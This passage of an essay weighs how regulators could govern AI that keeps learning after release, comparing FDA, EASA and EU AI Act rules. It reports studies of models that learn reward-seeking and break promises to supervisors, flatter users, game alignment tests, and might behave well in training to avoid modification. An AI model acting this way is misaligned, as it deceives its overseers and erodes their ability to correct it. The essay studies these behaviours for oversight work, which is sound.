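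Monthly testing also gives inadequate versions repeated chances to pass. If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the company tests one every month, the chance that at least one will pass within a year is 46%. A careful plan would account for this, perhaps by requiring a second test on new photographs.

Suppose the engineers discover that the same photographs also reveal glaucoma, another eye disease. They add glaucoma labels to next month's training data, and the new version passes every test for retinopathy. This change falls outside the plan because it gives the device a new intended use, even if the weights change no more than in an ordinary month. Using the software on children would also fall outside the plan. A third camera model would need a new submission too, since the plan names only two. A large change in the weights that improves detection of retinopathy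 would not need one.

Versions for individual hospitals would be harder to test. With 50 hospitals and monthly updates, the company would have 600 versions a year. A hospital with only 40 diseased patients in its test set might measure a detection rate of 90% when the true rate was anywhere from about 77% to 96%. The company could also test every local version on the shared photographs, but that might miss a fault caused by one hospital's equipment, which local training is supposed to handle. Personal adapters would have the same trade-off, with even less test data per user.

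### Aviation's exclusion of learning in operation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a guide for drone pilots, lists online learning systems among those the proposal does not cover, along with systems whose failure could be catastrophic. EASA said in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article about the proposal, that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". Developers should train models offline and release updates through a controlled and documented process.

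EASA's main reason follows from how it expects developers to prove that a model is safe. Engineers can check conventional software by tracing each part of the code back to a requirement, but nobody writes a requirement for each weight in a neural network. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA therefore proposed "learning assurance", which shifts much of the checking to the training data and the learning process. Developers have to show that the data represent the conditions in which the system will operate, and that the trained model performs well on data it hasn't seen. A model that learned in flight would train on data that nobody had checked and would change after its final test.

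In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) similarly said that a model's behaviour can't be separated from the data and learning process behind it, and that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates. Its approach includes configuration control, which means tracking exactly which version of a system is in use. If every aircraft in a fleet of 1,000 learned from its own flights, the fleet would soon have 1,000 different models, and an accident investigator would need to recover the weights in use at the moment of the accident.

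Frequent changes also make experience less useful as evidence. Suppose a certain failure is allowed at most once in 100,000 flight hours. To establish this from experience alone, with 95% confidence, a fleet would need about 300,000 hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would reach that total in 30 days. If the model changed every night, each version would have flown only 10,000 hours when the next one replaced it.

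The exclusion is partly a response to inexperience, and EASA describes it as applying "at this stage". The agency has been equally cautious about frozen models. In its 2024 guidance, it said it would initially accept no supervised learning in components that need either of the two highest assurance levels for aircraft. It set an even stricter limit for unsupervised learning, where the training data have no labels.

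The newest guidance is a draft from June 2026, Proposed Issue 03. EASA (2026) says it adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, including operations with no human user present. Adding reinforcement learning doesn't in itself permit learning in flight, because engineers can train a model in a simulator and freeze it before installation. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary of the draft's opening chapters, also describes "shadow operations", in which a system gathers real-world data before developers rely on it. Training the system offline on that data would allow it to learn slowly from deployment.

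None of these rules is final. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to comments on its first proposal. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

EASA's exclusion would not necessarily rule out a loop like Cursor's, because the model doesn't change while it answers a user. It is less clear whether a five-hour cycle could count as a controlled and documented process, since an aviation regulator would probably want far more evidence for each release than Cursor can collect in that time. The exclusion most clearly applies to systems that learn where they run, such as a cockpit model that keeps the changes it makes to itself during a flight.

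### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The AI Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness" after deployment, meaning it may learn and change while in use. Because of the word "may", a frozen model is still an AI system. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use, not on its adaptiveness, and the areas covered include hiring, credit assessment and medical devices. A frozen model that screens job applicants could therefore be high-risk. A spam filter would normally fall outside the high-risk rules even if it retrained every night.

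Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements. *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. *Recital 128* confirms that these changes can include a system "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

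This is close to the FDA's approach. The company with the retinal software could describe its monthly retraining once, and adding glaucoma would require a new assessment. But the Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must determine future changes. A provider can't list the weights a learning system will have next year, so it would have to describe a method and limits on the results. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

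Article 15(4) of the Act also addresses feedback loops, requiring developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. Suppose 10% of patients in each of two districts have a disease, and a model sends 50% of patients in the first district for a scan but only 20% in the second. If the scans are accurate and the records treat everyone else as healthy, the disease will appear to affect 5% of patients in the first district and 2% in the second. A model retrained on those records would send even fewer people from the second district. The developer could reduce the problem by scanning a small random sample of patients in each district and using the results to estimate risk.

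Article 15(4) comes closest of these rules to a training-signal test, because it applies when a system's outputs affect what it learns from. But it addresses bias and doesn't forbid such learning. A self-judging model like Kongsilp's, which got worse because it accepted its own failures, might comply if its mistakes didn't amount to bias.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation that entered into force on July 27, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for systems embedded in products. The later date covers medical devices, according to National Law Review. The regulation also amends the EU's basic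 aviation law, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes.

### A third of the original computation

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind ChatGPT, and these have applied since August 2025. Providers have to document their models, and providers of the most powerful ones also have to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider too only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

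Composer 2 is a plausible test case because Cursor built it from another company's model, Kimi K2.5. If Kimi K2.5 took 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, the threshold would be 10<sup>24</sup>. By the earlier estimate, the live loop would reach it after about seven months if a regulator added the cycles together. Cursor's extra pretraining on code would shorten that time.

No such threshold applies to the original provider. *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's summary of the guidelines, says that any later training by that provider, or on its behalf, belongs to the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. OpenAI could therefore have used any amount of computation to update GPT-4o without legally creating a new model. The rules would still require it to keep its documentation up to date, but the amount of computation would not trigger a new review.

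As a measure of danger, the threshold would be very lenient. For a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, a third of that compute is more than 300 times the level above which MIRI's draft treaty bans post-training. Fine-tuning on the ten harmful examples that undid much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training would use far less compute than the threshold. But the Commission designed the threshold to decide who must comply with a provider's duties, which for a modifier are limited to the modification. It would be unreasonable to impose those duties on every small company that adapts a model.

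### Models whose uses nobody can list

The FDA, EASA and the Commission wrote these rules for different purposes, but we can compare how their methods would treat three of the systems described earlier.

| Method | GPT-4o update of April 2025 | Cursor's live loop | Tablan and colleagues' agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a range of changes in advance | Outside the range if the plan had fixed the reward signals | Allowed while the method stays the same and tests pass | Allowed if the plan describes the stored lessons |
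| Forbid learning in operation | Allowed after a controlled release | Depends on whether a five-hour cycle is controlled enough | Unclear, because the agent learns but its weights don't change |
| Reassess after a third of the original computation | No reassessment, because OpenAI is the original provider | After about seven months, if the cycles add up | No reassessment, because no training takes place |

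An FDA-style plan depends heavily on intended use. The retinal software's use can be stated in one sentence, so the company knows what to test and the regulator can recognise a new use. The AI Act's high-risk rules have a similar basis. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that providers have to describe a "clear and unambiguous" intended purpose. A chatbot that helps people with both tax returns and grief has no such purpose, and a list of its common uses would soon be out of date.

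A long list of tests is a partial substitute. A developer could run 500 questions on each of 50 common uses, or 25,000 answers per update. At Cursor's pace, that would be about 44 million answers a year, which software could generate and score. It is harder to make sure the list leaves nothing important out. The April update would have passed a plan made up of OpenAI's existing tests, because none of them covered sycophancy.

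But a plan can also restrict how the developer produces an update. It could fix the sources of data, the reward and the amount of training, and require new approval for anything else. The April update would then have needed approval before release, because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' ratings. A reviewer could have noticed that change without predicting that it would lead to flattery. Restricting the training method seems to be the most useful idea to borrow from medicine for general-purpose models, since a developer knows its training method even when it can't list the model's uses.

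A plan would not catch every problem. Composer learned to make broken tool calls without any change to its reward, so its developers could have followed a plan exactly and still had the problem. To avoid delaying repairs, a sensible plan would let the developer return to an earlier checkpoint immediately and perhaps make a few kinds of fix that the regulator had already reviewed.

Aviation's rule is easier to transfer in one respect, because a developer can freeze a model between releases without knowing what people will use it for. Approving each release is harder, because EASA expects a developer to declare the conditions in which a system will operate and show that it works within them. According to mefby, the 2026 draft includes language models under strict limits on how much damage a failure could cause, but says no one can currently certify artificial general intelligence. A regulator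 that applied EASA's standard to chatbots would probably have to refuse most of them. If it kept only the freeze, it would stop unsupervised drift but allow almost any change in the next release.

The Commission's computation threshold is the simplest of these methods to apply to a general-purpose model because it does not require a list of uses. It would be more informative if it also covered the original provider, counted successive updates together and triggered new tests. Even then, it would miss small updates with large effects, so it could only supplement a review of changes in the training method.

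Regulators could avoid some of these problems by reviewing specific products built on a general-purpose model. An assistant that sorts emergency patients has a definite use, even if its underlying language model has thousands. Its manufacturer could test it and write a change plan, but only if the model's supplier cooperates. If the supplier replaces the model every few weeks, the assistant changes without any action by its manufacturer, perhaps in ways the plan doesn't cover. The manufacturer would need a contract requiring the supplier to keep a fixed checkpoint in service until the manufacturer had tested the next one. If the supplier released new weights every five hours and the manufacturer's tests took a month, the supplier would have to keep more than 140 old versions running or let the manufacturer skip most of them.

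## Which danger would justify a limit

Medical and aviation regulators know what they are trying to prevent, such as missed diseases and crashes. Proposals to ban self-improving AI address less familiar dangers, at least three of which could arise when a model learns while deployed. Training could change the model's goals, make it more capable before anyone notices, or leave a company running versions that nobody has assessed. The evidence is much stronger for some of these dangers than for others.

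### Changed goals

A model that behaves well in training may do so for different reasons. A coding model might write good code because users want it, or because it has learned to aim for high scores from its grader, the automated process that evaluates its answers. Its behaviour is the same either way until the grader's scores stop matching what users want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such a disagreement in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They trained two copies of the same checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the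 other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
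|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers also tested style choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader when its preference conflicted with that of users or leadership. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the results changed comparatively little during the run. This is good evidence that training had made the model more sensitive to the grader specifically, rather than to any preference it had read about.

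The results apply only to the coding tasks tested, and the trend was stronger on some than on others. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, in which the effect didn't appear. One failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

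There is also a general theory of why training might favour it. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a similar idea from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. If training makes each answer more common in proportion to its reward, the equation is:

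change in a trait's share = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward

For example, half of a model's answers might involve reasoning about the grader and earn an average reward of 0.7, while the others earn 0.6. The covariance between this trait and reward is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025. Dividing that by the average reward of 0.65 gives the change from one round of training, which raises the share of answers with the trait from 50% to about 53.8%. After 20 rounds the share would be about 96%, even though no developer decided to reward reasoning about the grader.

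More varied training might strengthen this effect. If a developer spreads 1,000 rounds of training evenly over ten tasks, a trick that works on only one task gets 100 rounds of reinforcement. Over 1,000 tasks, it gets one. A habit of working out what the grader wants can gain from all 1,000 rounds either way. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In its toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare. But Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motives that training could favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

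Reinforcement learning from live users involves the same kind of selection, and users' requests are extremely varied. Composer's needless questions spread because they were associated with better scores. However, none of the o3 checkpoints was learning from live users, and live training differs in ways that probably weaken the effect. Live updates are usually small additions to a finished product that has normally had some safety training. The score also comes largely from users, so a model that aimed for a good score would be aiming to please them. That is closer to what developers want, but it can lead to flattery, as in the GPT-4o update, or manipulation, as in Williams and colleagues' chatbots.

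The theory doesn't apply to every system that learns in service. An ad ranker cannot represent a grader, and next-word training on web pages involves no reward. But next-word training can still change behaviour. Højmark and colleagues trained only an adapter for each copy, on only about 20 million tokens of documents, and this was enough to determine whether the late checkpoint usually broke its promise. A monthly refresh or a personal adapter might therefore change a model's conduct, as research on emergent misalignment also suggests.

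Training can also improve a model's conduct. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to strengthen traits such as truthfulness and risk awareness, and the models improved on most of the 50-plus alignment benchmarks. A rule against all updates would prevent this kind of training on a deployed model too.

### Sudden gains in ability

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Beijing red line and describes two ways AI could improve very quickly, both of which it calls "speculative hypotheses". In recursive software research, AI agents improve the algorithms behind AI, which makes them better at finding further improvements. In recursive learning, the learning mechanism stays fixed, but the model gets better at using it. For example, a model might write training data, train on it and become better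 at writing such data.

Clymer and colleagues define the danger narrowly. AI agents would have to be able to reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year. They would have to do so with less than 100 times the computation that leading developers use for training, and with no more help than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills could give.

Online updates could lead to recursive learning only if each round made the next one more productive. If the first round of training adds 10 points to some measure of ability and each later round adds 80% as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 50 points. If each later round instead adds 110% as much, 20 rounds add about 573 points. The existing loops look more like the 80% case, or worse. Kongsilp's self-judging models lost most of what they had learned, and SEAL's updates interfered with one another.

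*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a similar problem in a loop much closer to AI research. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model to propose research ideas, and rewarded it for how well the ideas performed when software carried them out. Late in training, two common ideas accounted for 119 of 128 samples. The model's reasoning had also become shorter, and it had settled on ideas simple to implement.

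Training after pretraining can still add a lot of ability. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and attributes 18 months of gains to later training alone. If this is right, a rule triggered only by new pretraining runs would have missed all of those gains. A loop that releases an update every five hours could spread an equally large gain over about 2,600 releases in the same period.

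Measured gains can also exaggerate how much new ability a model has. In *CO-GRAFT*, Selvendran (2026) studied search agents that gained up to 32 percentage points from reinforcement learning. Selvendran combined each trained agent with its untrained version, for example by having one write the search queries and the other extract the final answer. Better queries never accounted for more than 15% of the gain. Answer extraction accounted for more of it in larger models and in those that already gave well-formatted answers. Getting better at extracting answers is useful, but it is less worrying than learning to investigate a new subject.

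The evidence for AI speeding up AI research has become considerably stronger since Clymer and colleagues wrote. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders can't easily check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. But this evidence is about agents doing research, and it would be equally worrying if every model's weights were frozen on release.

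### Would an AI choose to improve itself?

Many accounts of runaway improvement include the assumption that an AI able to improve itself would do so. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that it would often have good reason not to, though he treats talk of an AI's reasons and fears as metaphorical. People worry about building a more capable AI because they can't guarantee that it will share their goals. An AI would have the same problem with its successor, even if the successor were the same AI after more training.

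In Salib's example, an AI trained to make paper clips has learned to value bending metal into the right shape. It uses the same reward to train an improved version. That version discovers that casting clips is more efficient and learns to value casting instead. It makes more paper clips, but by the first AI's standards it is a dangerous failure.

Whether an AI would refrain from self-improvement depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and making a successor share its goals. In three of the six possible orders, it recognises the risk before it can control a successor's goals, which gives it a reason to pause. Salib expects one of those three, because recognising the risk seems easiest and controlling a successor's goals seems hardest. He also argues that AIs could cooperate to avoid an arms race among themselves.

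Salib's argument is a reasonable objection to treating self-improvement as inevitable, but it offers little reassurance about online updates, because developers run them and Cursor's Tab model has no way to refuse one. If Salib is right, a sufficiently capable model might even have a reason to behave well during training so that its goals would survive. Højmark and colleagues mention avoiding modification as one possible motive for seeking a grader's approval. Developers could then find it harder to tell from training what goals the model was pursuing.

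### Versions that nobody has assessed

A safety assessment describes the checkpoint that the assessors tested. A company that releases a new checkpoint every five hours makes about 67 releases during a two-week assessment, so by the time the results arrive, users have a different model. This problem doesn't depend on any theory of how training affects goals or abilities.

Most of those 67 updates would probably change very little. But if each had a 0.1% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one would be 6.5% in two weeks and about 83% in a year. The o3 experiment also shows how much two checkpoints from the same run can differ. Assessors who tested only the early one would have found a modest sensitivity to the grader and missed the much larger one that developed later. However, much more training probably separated those checkpoints than separates 67 live releases.

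Anthropic's assessments show two ways to decide which models a safety finding covers. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its findings about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives coverage dates and describes a review process for models before internal deployment. One limitation it lists is that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale."

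Both approaches suit occasional major releases better than a live loop. METR's reviews cover the models that Anthropic had on July 15, and METR published one of the reviews on October 20. A company whose loop released a new version every five hours would have made about 465 releases between those dates. A finding that covers future models within a certain scope could last longer, but someone would have to check that each new version was still within that scope.

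Another option is to assess a company over a period of time. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks. A five-hour loop would produce about 134 releases in four weeks, and assessors could examine how the company controlled them without testing each one.

The October review adds a reason to watch for gains in ability between assessments. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. They thought this was mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight.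 If they are right, the finding would still hold after many updates that changed a model's habits, but not after updates that made it much more capable.

### What each test would detect

| Danger | Weight-change test | Training-signal test | Capability-gain test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed goals | Detects that a change is possible, but treats harmless updates the same way | Detects training on a model's own scored answers, but not traits from another model's text | Usually misses them |
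| Sudden gains in ability | Detects the update, but not the size of the gain | Detects loops like SEAL's, but not gains from text by people or other models | Detects them if the test covers the right skills and measures total change |
| Unassessed versions | Detects them, except when stored text or tools change the system | Misses versions trained on outside data | Misses versions with small gains |

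A weight-change test is best at detecting unassessed versions, since it shows when the model in service is no longer the one the assessors examined. It doesn't measure whether the new version is worse, so it makes more sense as a trigger for another assessment than as grounds for a ban. Of the three tests, only a capability-gain test measures sudden gains directly. It would also show whether a finding of low risk based on limited ability still held.

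None of the tests is good at detecting changed goals. A capability-gain test might have shown only ordinary progress in the late o3 checkpoint. A training-signal test would have covered o3's training, but also the training that made models more truthful. A training-signal test could also miss traits that pass between models. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's output even when the output seems unrelated to the trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the trait can change during transfer. Students of a teacher with a preference for vermilion eventually gained more of a preference for red and scarlet. An inspector who searched the training text for the teacher's trait could therefore find no sign of it, and could also be looking for a different trait from the one the student gained.

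A regulator would need to test behaviour to detect changed goals, for example with Højmark and colleagues' comparison of two copies of a model with opposite beliefs. Training both copies takes about 40 million tokens, less than 1% of the five billion assumed earlier for one cycle of a Cursor-like loop, so a company could probably repeat the comparison every week or two. But the comparison would measure only one kind of change in goals, and only in the situations the company chose to test.

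### Lighter measures

A staged release gives each new version to a small share of users first. For a busy product, this can expose common faults quickly. If Cursor sent 1% of Tab's requests to a new checkpoint, the checkpoint would handle about 2,800 a minute. A fault affecting one request in 10,000 would have a 95% chance of appearing within 11 minutes. Someone would still have to recognise it as a fault, which can be hard when users like the behaviour, as they did in the A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o.

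Rollback limits how long a fault lasts once a company has found it. It is less useful against sudden gains in ability, because a company can't recall weights that someone has already stolen. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend strong security before AI can improve rapidly, along with prompt disclosure of new dangers to governments. They also suggest that governments continually evaluate models in use inside companies. Although the Beijing red line prompted their paper, none of its four main recommendations would ban self-improvement.

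A fixed set of tests makes slow changes easier to see. However, Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model may do well on alignment tests because it aims for whatever its judges reward. If a company releases only versions that pass, it may also gradually select for skill at passing the tests. Keeping some tests secret and replacing them occasionally would reduce this problem.

A limit on total change most directly addresses the danger of unassessed versions. Assessors could take a snapshot of the model every two weeks and spend the next two weeks testing it. The version in service would then always be about 67 to 134 releases ahead of the latest assessed one. A regulator could limit the amount of training or measured improvement between those two versions, and require the company to pause updates at the limit until a more recent snapshot passed.

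Assessors might also be able to look ahead. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models often change along a nearly straight line during reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Researchers can therefore estimate a later version's weights from earlier ones:

estimated weights at step 300 = weights at step 200 + (weights at step 200 − weights at step 100)

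Assessors could test this estimated model before the real one existed. The method would be less reliable for live training, where users' requests change and engineers adjust the reward, but even a rough forecast could help assessors decide what to look for.

### When a ban might be worth its cost

For all three dangers, a ban on live updates would prevent only the harm that live updates cause. Companies could still train new versions offline and release them in larger steps, which is how GPT-4o became flattering. A ban would also stop companies from quickly training a fault out of a deployed model, as Cursor did with Composer's broken tool calls.

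For most current products, the drawbacks of a ban seem to outweigh the benefits. The evidence that live learning leads to sudden gains in ability is weak, and the evidence that it changes a model's goals comes mostly from other kinds of training. Live learning does create model versions that no one has assessed, but a limit on the total change to the weights would address this problem while still allowing repairs.

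The case for a ban is much stronger for a model capable enough to cause a catastrophe if its goals were wrong. Assessors could no longer consider it safe because of its limited ability, so they would have to rely on safeguards and on evidence about its goals. Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report, which covered particular models at a particular time, "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Until assessors can rule out misalignment more confidently, letting such a model change every five hours would be hard to justify, even inside the company that built it.
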